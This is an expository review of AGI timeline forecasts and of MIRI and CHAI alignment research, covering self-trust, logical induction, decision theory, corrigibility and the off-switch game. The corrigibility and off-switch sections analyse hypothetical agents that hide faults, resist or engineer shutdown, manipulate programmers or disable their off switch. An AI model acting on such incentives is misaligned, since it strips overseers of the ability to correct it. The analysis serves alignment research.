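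MIRI's clearest forecast is a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, which used the definition of AGI from a question on Metaculus, a forecasting site. Their median estimate was that AGI was 9 years away, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one researcher who said 52. MIRI added that AGI no longer seemed likely to be 30 or more years away. The poll is good evidence of what MIRI's staff believed, but weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive, because people who expect it soon have more reason to work there.

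A shorter timeline makes a long research programme less likely to finish before AGI arrives. Suppose that AGI, if it hasn't already arrived, has the same chance of arriving every year, and that the median is *m* years. The chance that it still hasn't arrived is then 1/2 after *m* years, 1/4 after 2*m* years, and 2^(−*t*/*m*) after *t* years. A programme that needs 20 years therefore finishes before AGI with probability 2^(−20/30), or 63%, if the median is 30 years, and 2^(−20/9), or 21%, if the median is 9 years.

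The same calculation applies to making people cleverer. If gifted children need 25 years to be born, grow up and learn the subject, their chance of being ready in time falls from 56% to 15%, unless somebody also delays AI.

A constant yearly chance of advanced AI arriving is unrealistic, since most people expect the chance to rise as the technology improves. If it rises steadily from zero, with the same two medians, the 20-year programme finishes first 73% of the time under the longer median and 3% under the shorter. The shorter timeline therefore hurts slow research even more than it does with a constant chance. The calculations also assume that the programme succeeds on schedule, which MIRI no longer expected of alignment research by 2023. Without these two assumptions, campaigning for a halt looks better by comparison, because it aims to delay advanced AI.

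### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, a research group co-founded by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers several times about when they expect advanced AI. For the first survey, in 2016, it polled researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years, so most of them didn't share Yudkowsky's expectation of a sudden jump.

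AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the next round, in which 738 researchers replied to an emailed invitation between 12 June and 3 August. Each saw only a random selection of the questions, a few of which had been reworded slightly since 2016. In autumn 2023, AI Impacts repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues.

The surveys had two main milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" means AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" means that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In some questions, AI Impacts asked for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of being reached, and in others it asked for the probability of reaching the milestone by a given year.

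| Milestone | 10% chance, 2023 round | 50% chance, 2023 round | 50% chance, 2022 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

All these dates assume that science continues without major disruption. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, so the two milestones should arrive at about the same time, but the researchers placed them 69 years apart. Perhaps "occupation" made them think of nurses and plumbers, while "task" made them think of computer work. Quoting only one of these medians can make the profession sound relaxed or alarmed, depending on which one is quoted.

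Between the two rounds, little more than a year apart, the halfway date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, and the one for full automation moved 48 years closer. ChatGPT came out in between. The respondents were different people, but AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates in 2023, so an unusual sample is probably not the whole explanation. The earlier forecasts can't have rested on much evidence if one year's news moved them this far.

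The 2023 respondents also gave several nearer milestones at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. These included building a website that processes payments and fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further). Forecasts like these are more useful for judging the forecasters because we can soon check them.

### Which forecasts anyone can score

Forecasters in 2026 still disagree widely. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, other specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from 20 April to 11 May. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts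 and 2047 for the superforecasters. Without that assumption, the dates would be later.

The panel defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is demanding, but it excludes the manual work that full automation of labour includes. The panel's median of 2050 is therefore not simply a correction of the 2047 or 2116 dates in the AI Impacts survey.

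| Who and when | Milestone | Date and probability | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Singularity | "Surprised" if before 2005 or after 2030 | Open until 2030 |
| Yudkowsky, 1997 | Singularity | Most probably 2008 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, by 1999 | Powerful nanotechnology | No later than 2010 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Singularity, through other people's research | 2020 | Wrong |
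| Yudkowsky, 1999–2000 | Self-improving AI | 2010 as a target, ideally 2005 | Target missed; not a forecast |
| Singularity Institute, 2001 | Its own AI surpasses people | 2005–2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | Singularity | 2005–2020, more likely 2008–2015 | Wrong |
| Amodei, 2013 | Vision system as good as the human visual cortex | "Maybe" in 10 or 20 years | Too vague to score |
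| AI researchers, 2022 | High-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2060 | Open |
| AI researchers, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Open |
| MIRI researchers, 2023 | AGI, as Metaculus defines it | Median of about 2032 | Open |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AGI, as most of the panel judge it | Median of 2050, if before 2100 | Open |

The very short forecasts had all failed by the end of 2020. They look worse than they otherwise would because short forecasts come due first. A 1999 forecast that AGI was certain to take a century would not yet count as a failure in the table, but it might still turn out to be badly wrong. Almost all of the failed forecasts were made by Yudkowsky as a young man, over about five years, so they are better evidence about him than about early alignment researchers in general. Vinge, who wrote before any of these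 forecasts were made, allowed for a wait of 37 years.

A missed date is also harder to judge when the forecaster gave no probability. If Yudkowsky had given 2008 a 10% chance, the miss would not count against him. His range of 2005 to 2020 is the fairest forecast to judge him by, because he explained how confident he meant to be.

Some forecasters now doubt the long dates. In an earlier round, Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked panellists how well the best AI would do on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected it to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute concluded from newer results that this expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is only a moderate reason to suspect that the same people's AGI dates are too late. A system can do far better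 than expected on programming problems and still fall short of skilled professionals in law or management, and the panel made its 2050 forecast when much of this progress was already visible.

MIRI's staff would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human took two decades to arrive, while the panel's median forecast for a less demanding milestone is 24 years away. One of the two groups will have proved substantially wrong by the 2040s.

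### Whether short timelines served fundraising

Some critics think the early dates for AGI have more to do with money than with evidence. One of them argued on LessWrong in 2019 that social pressures push people towards early estimates. The critic described an unnamed AI organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret because they might help somebody build it sooner. A colleague said this would make a very good lie, since nobody could disprove it. The critic didn't think most people were lying deliberately, and blamed wishful reasoning that they hid from themselves.

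The argument starts from the premise that a project looks more valuable to funders if success is near. The neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted in 2009 that his project would simulate a human brain within ten years. It won more than a billion euros from the European Union and didn't produce the simulation. Fear of a rival can also attract funding. In the 1980s Japan paid for a large AI project called Fifth Generation Computer Systems, and some American scientists later said that colleagues had exaggerated the threat from it to get money from their own government.

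Others on the forum objected that many people with short timelines worked for non-profits or universities, whose incentives differ from those of companies, although one participant pointed out that experts of every kind gain from announcing a danger that requires expert advice. Another objection was that AI professors had a motive to name late dates, because the field had lost funding after earlier waves of hype and many researchers regarded long timelines as the respectable, scientific view. Yudkowsky (2001) had agreed with a similar remark, that a forecaster who says 2040 or 2050 will never have to look foolish. A commenter on *Against AGI Timelines* adds that no timeline deserves to be the default, since the arguments for long ones are just as sketchy as those for short ones.

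Secrecy can also have an honest explanation. A physicist who thought in 1940 that an atomic bomb was possible had good reasons not to say why. One participant suggested, as a compromise, that forecasters publish their probabilities and say roughly how much of their reasoning is private. Outsiders still couldn't check the private part, but they would know how much they were taking on trust.

People may also plan for an early date without thinking it the most likely one. An extra year of research now may matter a great deal if AGI comes early, but it makes less difference if AGI comes late, because many others will have had time to work on the problem. This is a sensible reason to concentrate on early arrival, as long as nobody reports the planning date as a forecast.

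The charge that predictions were made to attract funding fits some of the evidence in MIRI's case. The offer to aim for 2005 in return for a hundred million dollars a year was a fundraising pitch, and so, in effect, was the claim that a small team could finish by about 2010. But Yudkowsky was already predicting a date of 2008 back in 1997, nearly three years before there was an institute to raise money for, so ordinary overconfidence explains that date better.

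The financial motive is also less clear for the later forecasts. A nine-year timeline helps an organisation raise money to warn the public, but makes it harder to ask donors to fund mathematical research that may take decades. Comparing what MIRI's staff told donors with what they told one another, or with how they saved for retirement, would give better evidence. Soares has stopped saving for retirement, which suggests that he, at least, is sincere.

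The estimate that the critic attacked in 2019, that AGI would arrive within about 20 years, could still come true by 2039. One participant in that discussion, who had shared some of the critic's doubts, admitted six years later that they had badly underestimated AI's practical and economic effects, and that the people promoting AI had been right about the direction, whatever their motives.

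## What the technical research produced

MIRI and CHAI published most of their best-known technical results between 2013 and 2017. MIRI's researchers studied how an ideal reasoner could change itself without losing its goals. CHAI's researchers studied when a machine that is unsure what people want would let them correct it. Both groups mainly proved theorems about idealised agents, and such theorems can be correct but depend on assumptions that no real system meets.

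### Trusting a successor

An AI that can rewrite its own code has to decide whether to trust the new version. If the new version is better at making plans, the old one can't predict everything it will do and must approve it on general grounds. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff made this a requirement of their work in 2013.

Yudkowsky wanted those grounds to be close to a mathematical proof, because small risks add up. If each rewrite independently has one chance in a thousand of corrupting the AI's goals, an AI that rewrites itself 10,000 times has about one chance in 22,000 of keeping them. In the 2013 strategy conversation published by MIRI, he said he would trust statistics about repeated draws from the same barrel, but doubted that testing could establish even a 90% chance that a superintelligence would work. Steinhardt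 didn't think safety should rest entirely on proving theorems. He pointed out that the brain survives damage partly because no small core makes all its decisions.

Proof runs into a difficulty that the logician Martin Löb discovered in 1955. Write □*p* for "the system can prove *p*". Löb's theorem, which holds for ordinary arithmetic and its extensions, is

□(□*p* → *p*) → □*p*

By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if I can prove *p*, then *p* is true" can also prove *p*. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics. A system that could prove the seemingly harmless claim "if I can prove the Riemann hypothesis, then it is true" could also prove the hypothesis itself. If the hypothesis is false, the system could therefore prove a false statement.

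Let *p* be "opening this valve is safe", and suppose the successor opens the valve only if it proves *p*. To approve the successor, the parent must prove that if the successor proves *p*, then *p* is true. Both use the same system of proof, so the parent can prove this only if it can already prove *p*. It would have to check every action in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. A parent with stronger axioms can approve a successor with weaker ones, but then every generation has weaker axioms than the last.

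The obstacle affects more than self-modification. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), an agent also can't fully trust another agent in its environment, even if it knows that the other reasons correctly within the same system. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) extends the problem to the standard logics of knowledge and belief that game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use. These logics become inconsistent once agents can make statements about their own reasoning, and the paper offers two replacements that avoid this.

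One way around the obstacle is to change the rule for when an agent may act. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) gets a basic version of self-trust by having the agent prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. He notes that someone had suggested this 13 years earlier. The agent still can't prove that its own proofs are reliable, so its designers have to be confident of that themselves.

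Another way is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) similarly suggests that a reasoner that weighs rough arguments could plausibly trust itself, although it isn't yet clear how.

Demski and colleagues have since proved, in results they describe as sketches, that under five assumptions one kind of agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent needs to know only what procedure it will use to make later decisions, not what it will decide. But one assumption limits each modification to a single response to a single observation. Another requires the agent to judge accurately how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is, like a chess player knowing how strong their next move will be before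 finding it.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a different, engineering approach to the practical worry, in which AI agents may modify only a small add-on and the software around a frozen model. A statistical gate checks every change against a fixed error budget, which stops small risks from adding up without requiring the system to trust its own proofs. This is a much easier case than MIRI's, because the gate can only select among behaviours that the frozen model already produces. The approach also doesn't answer Yudkowsky's worry about circumstances that no test covered, since a statistical guarantee holds only for conditions like those in which the data were gathered.

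### Logical induction

Probability theory normally assumes that a reasoner sees every logical consequence of what it knows, which no real reasoner does. For example, arithmetic determines whether a particular distant digit of pi is a 7, so an ideal reasoner would give it a probability of 0 or 1. Someone without time to calculate the digit should presumably say 10%. An AI is in the same position when it thinks about a computation it hasn't run yet, including its own future reasoning.

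The usual argument for the laws of probability is that if your beliefs break them, a bookmaker can offer you a set of bets that you will accept and that are certain to lose you money overall. Demski and colleagues point out that this is a fair test only if the bookmaker knows exactly as much as you do. That condition is hard to define when one of you has simply spent longer calculating.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the bookmaker with traders who have limited time to compute. The traders buy and sell shares in mathematical claims. Each share pays a dollar if its claim is true, and its price is the reasoner's probability for the claim. A separate program slowly proves some claims and disproves others. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The reasoner satisfies the "logical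 induction criterion" if no efficiently computable trader can exploit its prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

Suppose the market keeps charging 20 cents for claims that particular digits of pi are 7s, and the digits are always too far along for anyone to compute in time. A trader could sell one share in each claim. If the digits are as evenly mixed as they appear to be, the trader would pay out a dollar on about one share in ten and gain an average of 10 cents a share. By limiting how much it stakes at once, it could keep profiting indefinitely. A market that meets the criterion must therefore move its prices towards 10 cents, even if it starts with no information about how the digits of pi are distributed.

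The main theorem is that for any such proof-searching program, some computable reasoner meets the criterion. The proof lists all the efficient trading strategies, caps each one's losses and combines them into a single "trading firm". If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too. The reasoner sets each day's prices so that the firm can make almost nothing, which means that no trader on the list can exploit the market.

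*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a later presentation of the idea, calls it a "partial solution". The guarantee applies only in the long run, and the early prices can be almost anything. Running a growing list of trading strategies is far too slow to be practical. No outside academic reviewed the result for Open Philanthropy's 2016 assessment of MIRI, because MIRI hadn't yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Daniel Dewey and Paul Christiano reviewed it instead, after MIRI presented it to them in person.

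Logical induction also doesn't specify how an agent should act. Demski and colleagues want an agent that takes the actions it would have committed to in advance. Such an agent has to consider the belief states it might reach later, but a full description of one of those states is longer than any claim to which it has so far assigned a probability. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that deals with this problem. Demski and colleagues only conjecture that further conditions would produce a satisfactory decision theory.

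*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) placed this research within a wider set of problems. Traditional theories treat an agent as separate from its environment and able to model it in every detail. A real agent is part of the world, so its model has to fit inside the world it describes, and the agent has to reason about itself as a physical object. Logical induction addresses one of these problems, the limits on how much an agent can compute. Later work on it has also been mathematical, but researchers could test a language model against a limited version of the criterion. They could ask the model for the probabilities of many mathematical claims and check whether a simple betting rule could profit from them.

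### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Even an agent with sound reasoning may have the wrong goal, and then its makers need to be able to stop it. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. He noted that the AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. He proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

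*Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues including Armstrong, turned this into a general research problem. It defines a corrigible agent as one that tolerates correction and shutdown, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other agents.

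They then studied a much simpler case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, should meet five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
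4. Any agents it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise it does its normal job.

It is hard to set the right reward for shutting down. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 points to the agent, shutting down is worth 4, and the programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 50%. The agent expects 7 points. If it can give up one point to hide a fault that might make them press the button, it expects 9, so it hides the fault. If shutting down is worth 20 points instead, the agent does better by misbehaving on purpose until somebody presses the button.

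Adding a penalty for deception doesn't solve this, because the agent would then have a reason to look for ways of influencing people that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build a system that searches for ways to harm its makers, even if the makers expect the search to fail. They wanted a system with no incentive to look for such ways.

Utility indifference sets the reward automatically. If *N* is the agent's normal score and *S* is its score for shutting down properly, then whenever someone presses the button the agent receives *S* plus a compensation:

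compensation = (expected *N* if nobody presses) − (expected *S* if somebody presses)

In the first example the compensation is 10 − 4 = 6, which makes shutting down worth 10, the same as carrying on. The agent no longer has reason to give up a point to hide the fault. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent does shut down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up anything merely to change the probability of a press.

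"Corrigibility" also showed that compensating an agent for being shut down fails in two ways. One is that the agent has no incentive to make the systems it builds obey the shutdown button. Suppose it is writing software for heavy construction machinery, and making the machines obey the button would lower its score for normal work by one point. If the machines ignore the button, its score for shutting down falls by a million points, but the compensation rises by the same amount. The agent therefore won't give up even that one point to make the machines safe.

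The other failure involves a coin toss. The agent will get 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. It could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. A press earns the agent whatever score it expects when nobody presses, and with the arm in place, an unpressed button always means heads. The agent therefore expects 10 points with the arm, so it builds it. It acts as though pressing the button after bad news could prevent the bad news. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might plan to do damage whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button for it.

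Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the second failure. The first failure looked harder to fix because the compensation itself causes it. Armstrong's version avoids the first failure but makes the agent act on false beliefs, for example by accepting bad bets. Even the meaning of "shut down" is unclear if an AI is halfway through constructing a building. Stopping the machinery at once might endanger people nearby, while taking the building apart safely could keep the AI running for days. Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet solved even the shutdown button problem.

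Later researchers have worked on both the method and the problem. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied learning systems that people sometimes interrupt, and found conditions under which certain systems still learn the best behaviour as if nobody had interfered. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it worked out how to escape human control, it would switch itself off instead of doing harm. Soares and colleagues had worried that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down, but *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is not so serious. The argument is most convincing when the AI can reach its own off button, because it can then press the button itself. If its makers withhold the button until it has done some useful work, it again has a reason to manipulate them.

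The 2015 theorems apply to agents with an explicit utility function. Developers don't write one into a language model, so testing utility indifference directly in such a model would first require a way to train the compensation into it. Testing whether a model resists shutdown is easier, but it would test the concern that motivated the research, not the proposed solution.

### Functional decision theory

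In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a rule for how an agent should make choices. The agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output that would lead to the best result. This matters when something else has already run or predicted the same function, as could happen to an AI that has many copies or whose code others can read.

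The standard example is Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that contains $1,000. A very accurate predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. Causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice causes, recommends taking both boxes because the prediction has already been made. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take both boxes get $11,000 on average, while people who take only the closed box get $990,000. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because the predictor has in effect already evaluated the function that makes your choice.

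Evidential decision theory, which favours the choice that would be the best news, also recommends taking one box. It does worse in the smoking lesion problem, in which a hidden condition causes both cancer and a liking for smoking, but smoking is harmless. Evidential decision theory advises against smoking because smoking would be evidence of the condition, while functional decision theory allows it. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver will rescue someone stranded in the desert only if the driver predicts that they will pay once in town. Both older theories advise against paying after the rescue, so a driver who predicts well leaves their followers in the desert.

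The philosophical dispute is partly about whether these results are a fair test. A defender of causal decision theory can say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, and that once the contents of the boxes are fixed, taking both always gets $1,000 more than taking one. Demski and colleagues connect the dispute to self-trust, replying that an agent that follows causal decision theory and expects to face Newcomb's problem would, by its own theory, prefer to become a different kind of agent first.

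Functional decision theory lacks a full account of what would happen if a mathematical function gave a different output from its actual one. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, a related proposal from 2009, avoids some inconsistencies by having an agent choose the actions it would have committed to beforehand. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. It asks you for $10 if the coin lands heads, and gives you $100 if it lands tails and you would have paid on heads. Being willing to pay gains $45 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing heads, when it can no longer gain anything. Demski and colleagues work with this theory, but they say their version for reasoners that can't compute everything isn't very good. Experiments on trained models could show which decision rule they follow, but not which rule is rational.

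### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

MIRI's shutdown problem starts with an agent whose goal is already fixed. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), from CHAI, starts with a robot that doesn't know its goal. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from watching them, and assumes that they act as if alone. The paper turns this into a game for two players, a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is at the start.

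*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) defines the game formally. The game consists of the possible states of the world, each player's possible actions, the probabilities with which those actions change the world, the possible objectives and the reward under each. The definition also includes starting probabilities for the state and the objective, and a factor that gives later rewards less weight. The robot has to infer the objective from the person's behaviour, and the person gains by behaving informatively because a better-informed robot is more helpful.

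For example, suppose a cook wants to make a salad, which needs tomatoes and lettuce, but her robot thinks she might want soup, which needs only tomatoes. Working alone, she could fetch either ingredient first. With the robot helping, she should fetch the lettuce first, because the robot can then rule out the soup and start on the dressing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best behaviour for a person working alone is not always best in the cooperative game. They also showed how to reduce the search for the best joint strategy to a standard type of planning problem in which the planner can't observe everything that matters.

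These planning problems quickly become very large. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents a faster method and uses it to solve bigger games, including a cooking game with various numbers of possible recipes. By the paper's own account, the work is still far from handling the complexity of the real world.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that the game leaves out an important difficulty, which is that people usually aren't aware of all their preferences. If the person knew exactly what she wanted, an efficient solution might be for her to give the robot her goal in code, which it could then pursue by ordinary methods. The paper still credits the game with two insights that also motivate reward modelling, in which developers train one model to predict what people will approve of and use it to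 train another.

Developers have since used reward modelling widely on language models, but they commonly train the language model to score well on a reward model they have already built. This is closer to what Russell calls the standard model than to a robot that stays unsure of its goal, so the success of reward modelling is only weak evidence for CHAI's design.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea to the problem that MIRI had studied the year before. In the game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much it is worth to the person it serves. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or defer by telling the person its plan and letting her either allow it or switch the robot off.

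Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot defers to a person who always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when the action is bad. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the robot has an incentive to keep its off switch. Utility indifference, by contrast, could at best make the robot neutral about being switched off.

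Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, for a robot, deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad. This result depends on the robot treating the person's decision as information. If the person switched the robot off at random, deferring would never be better than the best alternative.

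People make mistakes, though. If the person errs with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

The value of deferring to the person falls to 2, the same as acting at once, when the error rate *e* reaches 0.4. Above that rate, the robot does better by ignoring the person. Repeating the calculation for robots that are surer the action is good shows that the robot's confidence matters just as much.

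| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

With these payoffs, the robot defers only if it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 99% sure it is right will therefore defer only to a person it thinks has less than a 1% chance of being wrong.

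Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which the person errs more often when little is at stake. They found that the robot's incentive to defer grows with its uncertainty and with how strongly the person's decision responds to the true value of the action. The incentive weakens with how good or bad the robot expects the action to be and with the chance that the person will overrule the robot's best guess. The robot stops deferring if the second effect is larger than the first.

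A robot should sometimes not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible. Designers also can't solve the problem of robots resisting shutdown by making them extremely unsure of everything. A robot does the most good when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a similar balance. If the robot is too certain and knows the person is irrational, it has less reason to let her switch it off, and if it is too uncertain, it becomes too inefficient to be useful.

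This creates a serious problem if the robot has a wrong model of the person. Suppose she errs 10% of the time, but the robot believes she errs 50% of the time. Deferring to her is worth 5, but the robot values it at 1, so it acts at once for an expected value of 2. It disables its off switch while trying to help, and she can no longer correct its mistake about her.

Soares and colleagues had already raised a broader version of this objection. They imagined an AI that is supposed to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what causes it. Its programmers expect to correct it by expressing displeasure. The AI would willingly learn whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, but would still resist being switched off to stop it drugging people. It is uncertain about the facts its programmers told it to learn, but not about the rule it uses to interpret them.

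Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot overconfident in its estimates will be hard to correct. They leave the effects of wrong models to future work and suggest designing robots that behave well with a range of possible people. In the example above, a robot might treat any error rate from 10% to 50% as plausible, which makes deferring worth between 1 and 5. If it defers, it can lose at most 1 point compared with acting at once, whereas if it acts, it can give up as much as 3. A robot designed to minimise its greatest possible regret would therefore defer.

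That is a reasonable answer to moderate mistakes about the person, provided the truth lies within the range the robot considers. It doesn't fully answer Soares and colleagues, because the designers still have to choose the range and the learning rule, and they may get either wrong. The robot may also have other sources of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it might disable its switch, find out more about what the person wants, and then decide whether to go ahead.

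They derived these results mathematically and didn't train a robot to play the game. In a trained system, researchers would have to find out whether it represents uncertainty about people's goals, and whether it defers because of that uncertainty or because training rewarded it for asking permission. In the second case, it might behave well in every test and still lack the incentive the theorem describes.

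## The view that the technical programme failed

People who say the technical programme failed mean that it did little to make real AI systems safer, or that it produced too little for the time and money spent. Nobody seriously disputes most of the theorems in the previous section. The criticism is mostly of MIRI, which now agrees with much of it.

### Karnofsky's objections of 2012

By 2012, people had repeatedly asked Holden Karnofsky's charity evaluator, GiveWell, to assess the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell didn't recommend the institute. He had three main objections to its reasoning and several more to the way it worked.

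Karnofsky first argued that a supposedly Friendly AI would be dangerous. Even if the institute built one and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the argument that it was safe, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. The programmers might express their values wrongly, or express them correctly and find that the values themselves were catastrophic. The AI's way of learning about the world might also have a flaw that would show up only after the AI had changed a great deal. He thought complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this plan left no room for experiments.

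Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute had ignored the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given a fixed set of data, but a tool reports the result to the user while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Nearly all the software Karnofsky knew of could run as a tool, so he expected that AGI could too. He argued that a tool would have no reason to trick anyone, and that it might help people so much with designing a safe agent that all earlier work on Friendliness would become useless.

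Some people had told Karnofsky that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before anyone else did. He answered that a programmer reckless enough to do this wouldn't slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, so security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents would be more useful than the theory.

Karnofsky also thought the institute was preparing for a very specific future. In an exchange between Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), Tallinn hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it began to behave unexpectedly, but admitted that nobody knew how far off the need for such work was. This was Karnofsky's worry, and he compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He also suspected that intelligence and friendliness might not be separable in practice. As far as he knew, the makers of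 IBM's quiz-playing program Watson could judge its intelligence only by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

Karnofsky concluded that the institute's work would probably not affect the risk of extinction, and that if it did, it would increase the risk.

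Karnofsky also doubted the institute itself. He thought it had few impressive achievements or endorsements after twelve years, and that its goals were either basic, such as a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers. Its core staff seemed to spend more time on blog posts and rationality training than on theory. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and enjoyed them, but he thought they didn't prove that Yudkowsky was rational, just as good essays about basketball wouldn't prove that their writer could play. The institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of its budget for that year.

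### The replies

Muehlhauser, who by then ran the institute, had read a draft. He generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about the organisation's past competence, or wrong but not yet clearly answered in writing. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled phoning the institute's advisers when he took charge. Most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he couldn't run the organisation himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either. Two former employees had taken the money. The institute had won judgments against both and recovered several thousand dollars.

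Muehlhauser also explained the lack of research. He said that a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and that the institute had spent its time building a community because it had neither. This is a fair excuse for the years before 2013, but a weaker one for the years after, when MIRI did research full-time. Even in 2015, though, MIRI spent less than Muehlhauser had said a team would need.

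He answered the first objection by arguing that building a Friendly AI might well be very hard, but that not trying was worse. He also argued that tools wouldn't remove the problem, because even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent.

Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He thought the instruction to show the user the best plan hid most of the difficulty. Even a route planner may not check every route, and the good one it finds then depends on the rules of thumb it uses to search. An AGI would have to search vastly more plans, so its suggestions would depend heavily on features of the search that its makers might not understand.

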